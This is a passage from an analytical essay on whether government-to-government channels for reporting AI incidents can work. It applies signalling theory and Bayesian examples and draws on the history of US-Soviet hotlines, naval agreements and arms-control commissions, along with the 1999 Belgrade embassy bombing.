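For example, suppose AI incidents range in severity from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The government receiving a report (the receiver) wants its response to match the severity, while the government responsible for the incident (the sender) wants a response 10 points milder. If the receiver took exact figures at face value, the sender would report a 60 as a 50, and the receiver would learn to correct for this. On the model's usual assumption that each side's loss grows with the square of the error, the sender can credibly report only whether the severity is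 above or below 70. If the sender wants a response only 5 points milder, it can credibly use three categories, with boundaries at about 53 and 87. If it wants a response 25 or more points milder, its reports contain no information about severity.

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* tested the theory in a laboratory and found that messages did become less informative as preferences diverged. Governments differ from laboratory subjects in many ways, but the effect plausibly runs in the same direction for them. This suggests that two rivals will find it easier to exchange credible warnings about a malfunction that frightens them both than credible statements about what they would do over Taiwan. It also suggests that an incident form with ten levels of severity might convey no more than a form with two.

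### A call about an intrusion

The numbers in this illustrative example are all invented. An AI system has broken into a government's computers from abroad. Before hearing anything, the government puts the probability that the intrusion was deliberate at 0.3 and the probability that it was an accident at 0.7. It then receives either a message from the other government saying it was an accident or no message at all.

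Bayes' rule gives the probability that the government should assign afterwards:

P(deliberate | message) = 0.3 × P(message | deliberate) ÷ [0.3 × P(message | deliberate) + 0.7 × P(message | accident)]

Suppose that of 1,000 such intrusions, 300 are attacks and 700 are accidents. If innocent governments say "accident" 95% of the time, they send 665 honest messages. If attackers say it equally often, they send 285 false ones. The probability of an attack after hearing the message is then 285 ÷ (285 + 665) = 0.3, the same as before. The government receiving the message has learned nothing about whether the intrusion was an attack, even though the equipment worked perfectly.

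Now suppose the message has to come with evidence, such as logs showing how the system escaped, and an attacker could produce convincing evidence only 10% of the time. There are still 665 honest messages but only 30 false ones, so the probability of an attack falls to 30 ÷ 695, or about 0.04. Suppose instead that no evidence is required, but an attacker would call only half the time, perhaps because some attackers don't want to discuss it. Then 150 attackers and 35 innocent governments stay silent, so silence raises the probability of an attack to 150 ÷ 185, or about 0.81.

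| What the government observes | Chance of this after an accident | Chance of this after an attack | Probability of an attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Accident", which attackers say equally often | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| "Accident", with evidence that attackers can rarely supply | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| "Accident", when attackers call half the time | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Silence, when attackers call half the time | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
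| Silence, when neither type usually answers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The last row shows why an unreliable channel is nearly useless. If a country usually doesn't answer the phone, whether or not it has done anything wrong, the caller learns nothing from an unanswered call.

But a reliable channel also makes silence more alarming. When attackers call half the time, a call lowers the probability of an attack to 0.18 and silence raises it to 0.81. Weighted by how often each happens, these average out to the original 0.3. The same holds for any evidence, so if a call is reassuring, silence has to be alarming. The 35 innocent governments that stayed silent, maybe because the duty officer was ill or a minister wouldn't approve the text, are worse off than they would have been without a channel. If innocent governments missed a fifth of their calls instead of a twentieth, silence would raise the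 probability of an attack only to about 0.52.

The example also shows how much a call's credibility depends on evidence. In some economic models a sender can withhold information but not lie, and in others it can lie freely. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these as two ends of a continuum. A telephone call without evidence is close to the free-lying end. Evidence moves it towards the other end, but sharing that evidence can harm the sender. The logs that prove an accident might also reveal how the model works or which foreign networks it had been exploring.

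In *Arms Control* (1960), Schelling proposed a standing force of observers for nuclear crises, who would go where the other country invited them and report home immediately through their own channels. The equivalent for AI might be a government letting a few foreign engineers into a data centre to look at one system. It is hard to imagine the American or Chinese government agreeing to this now, but Schelling expected governments in a real emergency to accept inspections they would normally refuse.

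Even perfect information would not remove every reason to fight. Fearon also described commitment problems, in which two countries understand each other but cannot trust each other to keep a bargain later. A country that expects its rival to become much stronger may prefer to fight now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to a race for artificial superintelligence, and considers commitment problems the greater danger in the period before one country gets there. If that is right, an incident channel does not address the main risk. A call confirming that the rival's new system is as powerful as feared might make war more likely.

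### Effects inside each government

To name a counterpart, a government has to decide which office is responsible. That office then has a reason to find out which companies to call and who can approve a reply, even before the first foreign message arrives.

Schelling considered this internal preparation a prerequisite. In a footnote to his proposal for observers, he wrote that sudden negotiation would be impossible unless each side had adequate communications within its own government and military. A channel doesn't work if a Treasury official can reach Beijing in two minutes but takes two days to reach the right engineer in California. A government can also name a contact and do nothing else, in which case the foreign caller reaches someone who doesn't have the information to help.

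Repeated contact might also help officials work with their foreign counterparts. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* (1974), objected to treating each state as a single actor, because parts of one government often deal directly with parts of another without close control from their cabinets or chief executives. They called this transgovernmental relations. Personal contacts among officials make it easier, as do conflicts between departments, since a ministry that is losing an argument at home may find an ally in its foreign counterpart.

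The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter was more enthusiastic. In *The Real New World Order* (1997), she argued that networks of regulators, judges and other officials were becoming the most widespread and effective form of international governance. Her best example was the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, which central bank governors had created simply by agreeing among themselves. In 1988 the committee adopted standards for how much capital banks had to hold. The standards were not formally binding, but the committee's members put them into effect at home.

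Another of Slaughter's examples is closer to an incident channel. Under positive comity, American and European competition authorities alert each other to violations, on the understanding that the responsible authority will act. This depends on the two agencies having a similar idea of what a violation is, which regular contact can help to produce. Likewise, two governments that have spent a year comparing their tests of AI models are less likely to misunderstand an urgent warning about "loss of control".

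A network can also be useful in an emergency because its members already know each other. During the financial crisis of 1997–98, officials at the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve called their foreign counterparts instead of going through the State Department, according to Carnegie's *Governing Global Economy Through Government Networks* (2000), a summary of a talk by Slaughter. This somewhat supports giving the AI talks to a Treasury Secretary, though the relationships that mattered in 1998 were with people who worked on the same problem every day.

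In *A New World Order* (2004), Slaughter also reported legal scholar Kal Raustiala's view that networks can make formal agreements easier to reach. As regulators adopt similar rules and methods, a treaty requires less change from each of them. How often this happens is an empirical question. Slaughter later told strategy+business that in the 1990s she had optimistically described networks as "a kind of panacea".

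Keohane and Nye's account may not fit the United States and China, because it describes officials whom their leaders did not closely control. In 2026 the two presidents announced the AI dialogue themselves and put senior economic officials in charge. Those officials can exchange vocabulary, but they have little freedom to solve problems quietly.

Contact may also favour the better organised government. Keohane and Nye found that Canada and Spain each gained an advantage in dealings with the United States when Washington was divided and their own policies were fairly unified. A disciplined Chinese delegation might gain a similar advantage over an American one whose members disagreed about chip exports, and an American delegation could likewise benefit from rivalry among China's ministries.

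### How a channel could do harm

Economists use the term moral hazard for people's tendency to take more risks when something protects them from the consequences. A hotline could have this effect on a military. If a navy runs 100 patrols a year near a rival's coast, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fight, it can expect 0.1 fights a year. If a hotline halves the risk of each patrol by making misunderstandings easier to clear up, and the navy still runs 100 patrols, the expected number falls to 0.05. But if the navy feels safe enough to run 200, the number returns to 0.1, and if it runs more than 200, fights become more likely than they were without the hotline.

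Even at 200 patrols, the two countries don't fare equally, because the navy gets twice as many patrols for the same risk while its rival has to watch twice as many ships. A country that mostly sees itself as the target of such patrols can therefore rationally object to a safety measure, and Chinese officials have made roughly this argument about American operations near China.

The argument works only if the people taking the risks know about the channel and care about the danger it reduces. It is less convincing for AI companies deciding whether to release a model, because an accident would hurt their customers and reputation even if the Treasury could explain it to Beijing. It is more convincing for militaries and intelligence agencies. If their main worry about an autonomous drone or hacking system is how a rival would react to a malfunction, a reliable way to tell the rival it was an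 accident could persuade them to deploy the system.

The same phrase is useful to an attacker. In the intrusion example, a call lowered suspicion from 0.30 to 0.18 when attackers called half the time, so an attacker who called was more likely to get away with it. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* describes an old case from Xenophon, which Isegoria's *Don’t speak directly at him, but speak seriously to some serious audience* (2026) reproduces. The commander of a Greek army leaving Persia asked to meet the Persian commander because he believed personal contact was the best way to end their mutual suspicion. The Persians used the contact to kill the Greek leaders.

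Schelling faulted the Greeks for assuming that only trust could protect against the dangers of distrust, not for talking to their enemies. In his 1960 essay he preferred the habits of ancient despots, who exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass. A government that uses an incident channel in this spirit would keep its own monitoring running during the call and check the other side's explanation.

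Once one government values a channel, the other can suspend it as punishment, as China did with several military contacts in 2022. The threat works best for the side that needs the channel less, and it is most tempting in a crisis, when the channel would be most useful. Supporters who call a channel a major achievement may increase this temptation by showing the other government how much a suspension would hurt.

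Suspending a channel also makes silence uninformative. If a government has stopped answering because of an arms sale or a tariff, its silence after an AI incident is equally likely whether the incident was an attack or an accident. The other government then has to decide what to do using its original estimate of 0.3.

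## What did Washington and Moscow use their channels for?

The United States and the Soviet Union have probably left more evidence about channels than any other pair of rivals, and historians can now read many of the messages they exchanged. The two countries began with a hotline in 1963. Over the next quarter-century they added an agreement between their navies, commissions to hear complaints about treaties, and two notification centres.

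### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, negotiated through ordinary diplomatic cables and, when those were too slow, through radio broadcasts. On 26 October Khrushchev proposed the outline of a settlement in a long letter to Kennedy. The American embassy in Moscow received it in the late afternoon, but the last section reached the State Department nearly 12 hours later. Before Kennedy could reply, Khrushchev broadcast a second letter with harder terms. Soviet diplomats in Washington also lacked a fast way to reach Moscow. Their ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that a Western Union messenger came by bicycle to collect the embassy's coded telegrams.

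The two governments signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Text gave both leaders time to think, left a record and avoided the mistakes interpreters make under pressure. Messages travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio route through Tangier as a backup. The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, and the receiving side translated. Operators tested the line every hour with harmless passages, including Shakespeare and Mark Twain from the American side. The governments later moved the link to satellites and added fax machines.

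The hotline was tested for nearly four years before either leader used it. When war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours on 5 June 1967, the US Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, first wrote to the Soviet foreign minister through ordinary diplomatic channels, at 5:25 a.m. Washington time. At 7:59 a hotline message arrived from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who wanted President Lyndon Johnson to use his influence on Israel. The two leaders exchanged 20 hotline messages before the war ended on 10 June, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that week.

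The hotline equipment sent messages quickly, but the people using it took longer to respond. On 10 June, Johnson approved a message at 11:54 that left at 11:58 and reached Moscow at 11:59, according to a note in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. On 5 June, the line ended at the Pentagon, so the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had to telephone Johnson to tell him that Kosygin wanted to reach him. Johnson's answer went out an hour after that call, according to the timeline in the LBJ Library's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*.

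### What one exchange changed

On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Sinai coast, and killed 34 of its crew. The commander of the US Sixth Fleet did not yet know who the attackers were. He ordered two aircraft carriers to launch eight armed attack planes with fighter cover "to defend USS Liberty", according to a document reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*.

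Sending American warplanes towards Egypt was risky because Egypt had falsely accused American carrier aircraft two days earlier of joining Israel's air strikes, and an Egyptian or Soviet radar operator might have taken the flight as proof. Once Israel had admitted the attack, Johnson told Kosygin on the hotline that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the ship in error. He said the planes were going only to investigate, and asked Kosygin to inform the proper parties. About an hour later, Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. The fleet recalled the planes before they reached the ship.

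So the message did change what Kosygin did, because he would otherwise have had nothing to pass on. It is harder to show that the message prevented anything, because the published record contains no sign that Soviet or Egyptian commanders were about to respond to the planes. Johnson's staff had also told the Soviet embassy in Washington, so the hotline may have saved only an hour or two.

Kosygin had some reason to believe Johnson's message, because the Soviet government had its own evidence of where the American carriers were. Soviet ships had been following them since 2 June and could confirm that they had stayed at least 200 miles from Egypt, Syria and Israel, according to a fleet telegram cited in the notes to the State Department's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*. Johnson had already relied on this on 6 June, when he asked Kosygin to correct the Egyptian accusation.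 But nobody on those ships could check the purpose of the flight on 8 June, and Johnson described it more mildly than the fleet had in its order. Israel's admission may well have made his description true by the time he sent it.

Two days later, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin used the same line to threaten that the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions, including military" if Israel did not stop. Johnson answered that he was pressing Israel to stop. He also moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, knowing that the Soviet ships would report it. The fighting ended that day. The hotline let both leaders follow each other's position hour by hour, but its effect is impossible to separate from those of the fleet, American pressure on Israel, and Israel having taken most of the ground it wanted.

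Later leaders used the hotline less than its fame suggests. In December 1971 Richard Nixon used it to press Moscow to restrain India in its war with Pakistan. In October 1973, during another Arab-Israeli war, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used it to accuse Israel of breaking a ceasefire. The next night he sent a far more dangerous message, warning that he might send troops to Egypt without the United States. Dobrynin read that message over the telephone, rather than sending it by hotline, to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's Secretary of State, whom he had dealt with in private for years. American forces around the world went on alert within hours, and Kissinger sent the reply through Dobrynin too. Neither government needed the hotline because each could reach a trusted counterpart by telephone.

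Jimmy Carter used the hotline in December 1979 to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had asked for help, though Soviet troops had just killed the head of that government. Carter said on television that Brezhnev was not telling the truth. The hotline had worked, but the exchange left Carter trusting the Soviet leadership less.

When Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, their only arms control treaty covered Antarctica. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than seven weeks later, but negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958. Alarm over the Cuban missile crisis more likely led to both agreements. The hotline still shows that two governments can set up a lasting channel without first agreeing on anything else.

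### A duty to report accidents

The Accidents Measures Agreement, which the two governments signed on 30 September 1971, specified what they should tell each other, which the 1963 agreement had not done. Each government must give advance notice of certain missile launches, and must immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. It must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create the same risk. The hotline is the preferred route for urgent messages of this kind.

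A planned launch has a date and a direction, so both governments can tell whether the duty to give notice applies. The duties on accidents leave much more to the judgement of the government that has one. In November 1979, a training program fed into an American warning computer made it look as if the Soviet Union had launched a mass attack. Brezhnev complained to Carter after the story reached the newspapers. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) attributes the decision not to escalate to one colonel, Stanislav Petrov. There is no public sign that Moscow told Washington about the false alarm at the time.

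False alarms could have started a war by accident, but neither government wanted to tell its main enemy that its warning system was faulty, and a legal duty to report was not enough to overcome that reluctance. A lawyer could argue that nobody broke the agreement, because a false alarm is not an "unidentified object".

### Thirty-three thousand messages

In the early 1980s two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, proposed joint centres where the two countries could manage nuclear crises and discuss their doctrines and forces. The governments agreed on a narrower role for the centres and, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting them strictly to nuclear matters. The agreement of September 1987 created two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry, which send each other the notices that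 other agreements require.

The work is deliberately routine. Messages follow agreed formats, so staff can send them without asking a minister. Staff on duty translate each incoming message immediately and pass it to the agencies that need it. Every two hours, they test the line with a person at the other end. In its first year, the American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet one. The State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012) quotes Madeleine Albright, a later Secretary of State, conceding that the centre "has not generated earth-shattering headlines".

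The American centre's director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov its yearly message counts for 2017 to 2022. They range from about 4,200 to about 6,600 and include messages to and from many other countries, since the centre now serves more than 50 governments. The totals for the six years are as follows.

| Agreement | Subject of the messages | Messages, 2017–2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 12,892 | 39% |
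| Vienna Document | Armed forces and exercises in Europe | 9,342 | 28% |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | Tanks, artillery and aircraft | 6,154 | 18% |
| Open Skies Treaty | Observation flights | 3,230 | 10% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical stocks and plants | 864 | 3% |
| Hague Code of Conduct | Missile and space launches | 581 | 2% |
| Three older US-Soviet nuclear treaties | Nuclear tests and medium-range missiles | 116 | Under 1% |
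| None (service and miscellaneous) | Maintenance and one-off messages | 76 | Under 1% |
| Cyber arrangements | Cyber incidents | 26 | Under 1% |

About 1 message in 440 fell outside any agreement. Governments sent the rest because they had promised to, in most cases as part of a deal to limit their forces or reveal something about them. The messages stopped when the deal that required them ended. The centre handled 578 messages under the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, the year the United States left it, and none in 2021, although the centre's staff and equipment had not changed.

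Rose Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, so she helped to create much of this traffic. She and Zhukov acknowledge that these numbers don't show that the centres reduced the risk of war, and they rely instead on two episodes.

On 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on higher alert after the terrorist attacks. The military link in the Pentagon was out of action, so the State Department used the centres, which exist for routine messages, to tell Moscow that the alert "is not directed at Russia". The staff in Washington have a framed copy of the message on the wall, according to Time. But Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, has recalled telling Vladimir Putin much the same thing by telephone that day. Putin wanted to help, and it's doubtful that Russia would have misread the alert even if the centres had been closed.

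In the other episode, in January 1995, Norway told the Russian foreign ministry that it was about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian defence ministry. Radar operators saw what looked like a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was opened. Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the warning would have reached the right people if Norway had sent it to the Russian risk reduction centre. That seems likely, because the centre is inside the defence ministry. But some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching missiles, so using the centre might have mattered less than the usual account implies.

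In a more recent and better-documented case, Russia used the risk reduction channel to notify the United States 30 minutes before it fired a new medium-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro on 21 November 2024. Meduza's *Russia pre-notified Washington about missile strike on Dnipro* (2024) reported that officials on both sides confirmed the notice. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, later said that no agreement had required it, according to TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*. Russia sent the notice because American satellites would detect the launch of a ballistic missile but could not immediately show what it carried.

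American officers therefore had half an hour to prepare for a launch they might otherwise have mistaken for a nuclear attack, but the notice did not help the people of Dnipro. It also made the strike safer for Russia, which is an example of moral hazard. Moscow might well have fired the missile without giving notice, but at greater risk.

### A warning about an election

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Putin agreed that the centres could also carry messages about cyber incidents. The best-known use came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election. The White House used the link to tell Moscow that it had detected malicious activity from servers in Russia against American election systems, and that interference would be unacceptable. Russia confirmed receipt the next day but did not give a substantive reply until after the election, when it denied the accusation.

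The message reached the right office on time. In December 2016, Obama said he had seen no further tampering with the election process after telling Putin in person, in early September, to "cut it out". If that warning worked, it did so weeks before anyone used the cyber link. The release of stolen emails, however, continued until the election. The link had come with a promise to exchange information about cyber incidents that might be mistaken for attacks, but in 2016 the United States used it to complain about one it believed was deliberate, and Russia could deny responsibility without consequence.

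The American centre also exchanges cyber notices with other governments. In 2020 it reported the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders got into several US government agencies through a software update. It sent that report through an arrangement under the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which is separate from the US-Russian link. Cyber incidents were still part of the centre's round-the-clock work in 2024 (Gamberini, 2024, *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)*).

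### Two navies

By the late 1960s Soviet warships were following American ones around the world, and captains on both sides often cut across each other's bows. After two serious collisions, in April 1970 and October 1971, naval officers negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement in two nine-day sessions, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The two governments signed it at the Moscow summit of May 1972.

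Its rules govern how sailors and pilots behave, not how many ships a country may own. Ships must keep well clear of each other, stay out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring in crowded sea lanes. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) also lists a duty on surveillance ships to keep a safe distance. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. A navy planning something that might endanger others must generally give three to five days' notice. After an incident, the navies exchange information through their attachés in the two capitals instead of through the foreign ministries, as the Federation of American Scientists explains. Delegations from the two navies meet once a year to review the year's incidents.

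This was both a channel and a substantive agreement. It is also the channel most likely to have changed behaviour. Historians usually quote more than 100 incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year by the mid-1970s. These figures are rough, and it isn't clear that both counts define an incident the same way. Officers may also have reported more near misses once they had an annual meeting to prepare for, which would make the real fall larger.

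American officials reported that incidents stayed well below their old level in the early 1980s, when relations were at their worst since the Cuban missile crisis. This suggests that détente, the general easing of tension in the early 1970s, was not the main reason for the decline, because détente had collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan.

At American insistence, the agreement contained no rules for encounters between submarines, and submarines went on colliding. An American submarine hit a Russian one near Murmansk in February 1992, and another did so in March 1993, when relations between the two countries were about as friendly as they have ever been. Good relations alone did not prevent collisions where there were no rules, though the comparison with surface ships is imperfect because submarines hide from each other.

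Separating the rules from the meetings is much harder. From a rule against aiming guns at a ship, a captain knows what to avoid, and the annual review means that an admiral may have to explain his conduct to a foreign delegation that has photographs. Each probably depended on the other. Without the review, arguments would have been left to the diplomats, who tended to turn them into protests. The officers at the review also needed the rules as a standard for deciding who was in the wrong. Captains on both sides wanted to avoid being rammed, which gave the navies a common interest that their governments often lacked.

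The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement did not stop captains who had orders to ram. In February 1988, two months after the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty abolishing their medium-range missiles, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union considered its own. The dispute was about who had the right to sail there, which the 1972 agreement did not try to settle.

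The annual meetings survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. The navies met in Moscow in June 2016 and in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017, when close passes by Russian aircraft were the kind of thing they had come to discuss, as EU Reporter (2017) noted. Passes of that kind had happened before both meetings, so the later reviews were not preventing them very well. The two sides had marked the agreement's fortieth anniversary together in Washington in 2012, but Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, saw no sign of a party for the fiftieth, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. (The United States and China began maritime safety talks on a similar model in 1998.)

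### Complaints under the treaties

American and Soviet negotiators expected arguments about compliance, so most of their arms treaties included a consultative body for discussing them. According to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), the two sides watched each other with satellites and other sensors and used these bodies to ask about what they had seen. The first, the Standing Consultative Commission of 1972, had no judge and could not give either side orders.

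One of the commission's successes concerned old missile launchers. Under a 1972 agreement, the Soviet Union could put more missiles on submarines only if it dismantled older launchers on land. In 1976 it fell behind on the dismantling and admitted this in the commission. It promised to finish by 1 June and to send no more replacement submarines to sea trials until it had. It kept both promises. The State Department reviewed the commission's early cases in a July 1979 report, reprinted in a U.S. Senate hearing.

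Both sides had reasons to settle this quietly. American satellites could count the launchers, so denying the delay was pointless. The remedy would take only weeks, and the Soviet navy wanted its submarines. Neither side had made a public accusation that it would have to back down from.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed new early warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside could help direct a nationwide missile defence. In July 1983 American intelligence spotted a huge new radar at Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia, hundreds of miles from the nearest border. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that it violated the treaty and asked for construction to stop. Starodubov called the charge "groundless", according to a press report in the CIA's archive, *Siberian Radar Facility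 Called Most Serious ABM Violation*.

The Soviet Union officially said the radar was for tracking objects in space. But in December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's staff, wrote in an internal note, since published by George Washington University, that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inwards. Another Soviet paper in the university's collection discussed what Moscow might get in return for dismantling the radar. It suggested leaving the other American accusations, which it called biased, to the commission instead of raising them at a summit, so the Soviet leadership was keeping its real bargaining out of the commission.

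The Reagan administration had little faith in the commission either. Everard's *The SCC and the First Reagan Administration* argues that Washington heavily played down its role between 1981 and 1985, after an active period under Carter. By 1985 there was "considerable sentiment" in the administration for scrapping it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*. Arguably, then, the commission failed because neither government gave it a fair chance. Moscow had its own complaints about American radars in Greenland and England, which Stefanovich (2020) considers important for understanding the dispute.

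The Soviet government changed its position because it stood to lose something it wanted. According to the New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, Washington told Moscow in 1988 that it would be impossible to conclude new strategic arms agreements unless the Soviet Union corrected the violation. Viktor Karpov, a senior Soviet negotiator, then conceded in private that the radar was in the wrong place and suggested that Moscow might have to destroy it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on those talks. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation in October 1989, six years after Starodubov's denial, and the Soviet Union dismantled the radar.

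The commission did little more than record the American complaint and the Soviet denial. The treaty was more useful because it contained a rule precise enough that a Soviet official, writing for his own colleagues, could look up the article and see that his country had broken it.

### What was left in 2026

New START, which entered into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two countries took complaints to the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year. Before the pandemic it handled disputes such as Russia's claim that it could not confirm that the United States had converted some submarine launch tubes and bombers to non-nuclear use. The two countries were still discussing such concerns in 2019, according to the State Department (2019).

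The governments agreed to halt meetings and inspections during the pandemic. NTI's *The End of New START* recounts that the United States tried to restart both in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused, and that in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The commission did not meet, even though the treaty required two meetings a year, and it could not have fixed the main reasons for the suspension. RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026) concludes that procedures in general rest on political and material foundations outside their remit. That is surely right about the commission, though it doesn't explain why some other procedures lasted longer.

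The routine notices under New START lasted longer than the meetings. In 2022, while the commission was idle and Russia was at war in Ukraine, the United States still sent 1,182 notices and received 891. These 2,073 messages made up about two-fifths of the American centre's traffic that year. Russia stopped sending notices when it suspended the treaty. The United States kept sending them until June 2023, hoping to persuade Russia to return, and then stopped too.

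New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally answered (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Russia says it will respect the limits as long as the Americans do. American officials already believed that Russia had "likely exceeded" the limits slightly at the end of 2025 (Liang, 2026, *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*). Without data exchanges or inspections, they have to rely on satellites and other intelligence. In *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists expects planners on both sides to assume the worst more often.

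On the day the treaty expired, the two governments agreed to restore high-level military dialogue after more than four years without it, according to AP's *US and Russia agree to reestablish military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026). They regained a channel as a substantive agreement ended, and although the dialogue can help prevent a clash, it does not give either side a count of the other's deployed warheads.

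The risk reduction centres are still working. When Russia tested its Sarmat intercontinental missile on 12 May 2026, the Kremlin said it had notified the United States and other countries, AFP's *Russia tests long-range missile after US nuclear treaty expires* (2026) reported. Such notices go through the Russian centre automatically, according to TASS. They do not depend on New START, because a separate 1988 agreement with no expiry date requires each country to give the other at least 24 hours' notice of a strategic missile launch.

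The launch-notice agreement has probably survived because a country that tests a missile wants everyone watching to know that it is a test. Withholding the notice would go against the sender's own interest, so it would be a poor way to punish the other side. New START's notices mostly gave the other side information about the sender's forces, which is valuable to the receiver and possibly uncomfortable for the sender, so Russia could withhold them as a punishment.

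Moscow has shown less interest in extending the practice. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called for a day's notice before every launch of an intercontinental missile, submarine missile or space rocket. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as unrealistic and muddled, according to Lenta.ru's *Стала известна реакция России на предложение США сообщать о запусках ракет* (2026) ("Russia's reaction to the US proposal to report missile launches").

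The state of the leaders' hotline is less clear. Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, said in 2023 that the two countries' communication channels were still being tested periodically. Peskov said in November 2024 that the two presidents had a secure line, with video, but were not using it. Trump and Putin have since talked by telephone many times and met in person, so they may not need it.

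This contact has not yet led to a new treaty. In late September 2026, Peskov said that talks on a replacement for New START should have begun "yesterday" because they would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Xi proposed eventually eliminating nuclear weapons, and Trump replied that it is "very hard" for a country to give them up once it has them.

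## Why do crisis calls go unanswered?

When Johnson or Kosygin sent a hotline message in 1967, the other replied, usually within hours. American officials trying to reach Beijing in a crisis have several times waited days for an answer or received none, and nobody has attributed this to equipment failure.

### Belgrade and Hainan

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with five guided bombs, killing three Chinese journalists. The US government said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military office, but many people in China have never believed the bombing was an accident. According to War on the Rocks' *Bombs over Belgrade*, little is settled beyond the basic facts of the bombing and the protests that followed.

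The hotline between the two capitals was about a year old. President Jiang Zemin spoke to Bill Clinton, at Clinton's request, on the night of 14 May, nearly a week after the bombing, according to *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. An American official complained of an "inexplicable delay" before Jiang would take the call, in a statement reproduced by the USC US-China Institute. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* lists the American call on the hotline as unanswered, which is slightly too strong because Jiang did eventually talk to Clinton.

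The Chinese chronology makes the delay easier to explain. Three days of often violent protests in Chinese cities died down on 11 May as news of Clinton's public apology got through, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Rejects Milosevic Claims, Doubles Air Attacks*. The American official said that China's state media had held the apology back for several crucial days. A special plane brought home the ashes of the dead on 12 May. On 13 May Jiang gave a speech praising the protests as patriotic, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records in its history of the episode, and he took the call the next night.

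By then Jiang could talk to Clinton having already condemned the United States in public and received an apology. If he had taken the call on the first day, he would have had to accept an American explanation while crowds were stoning the American embassy, or reject it and make the quarrel worse. No published document proves that Jiang waited for this reason, but the timing is consistent with it.

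The governments stayed in contact during the delay. Clinton received the Chinese ambassador at the White House on 13 May and signed a book of condolences, according to the foreign ministry's chronology. By the time the two presidents spoke, Beijing already knew what Clinton wanted to say.

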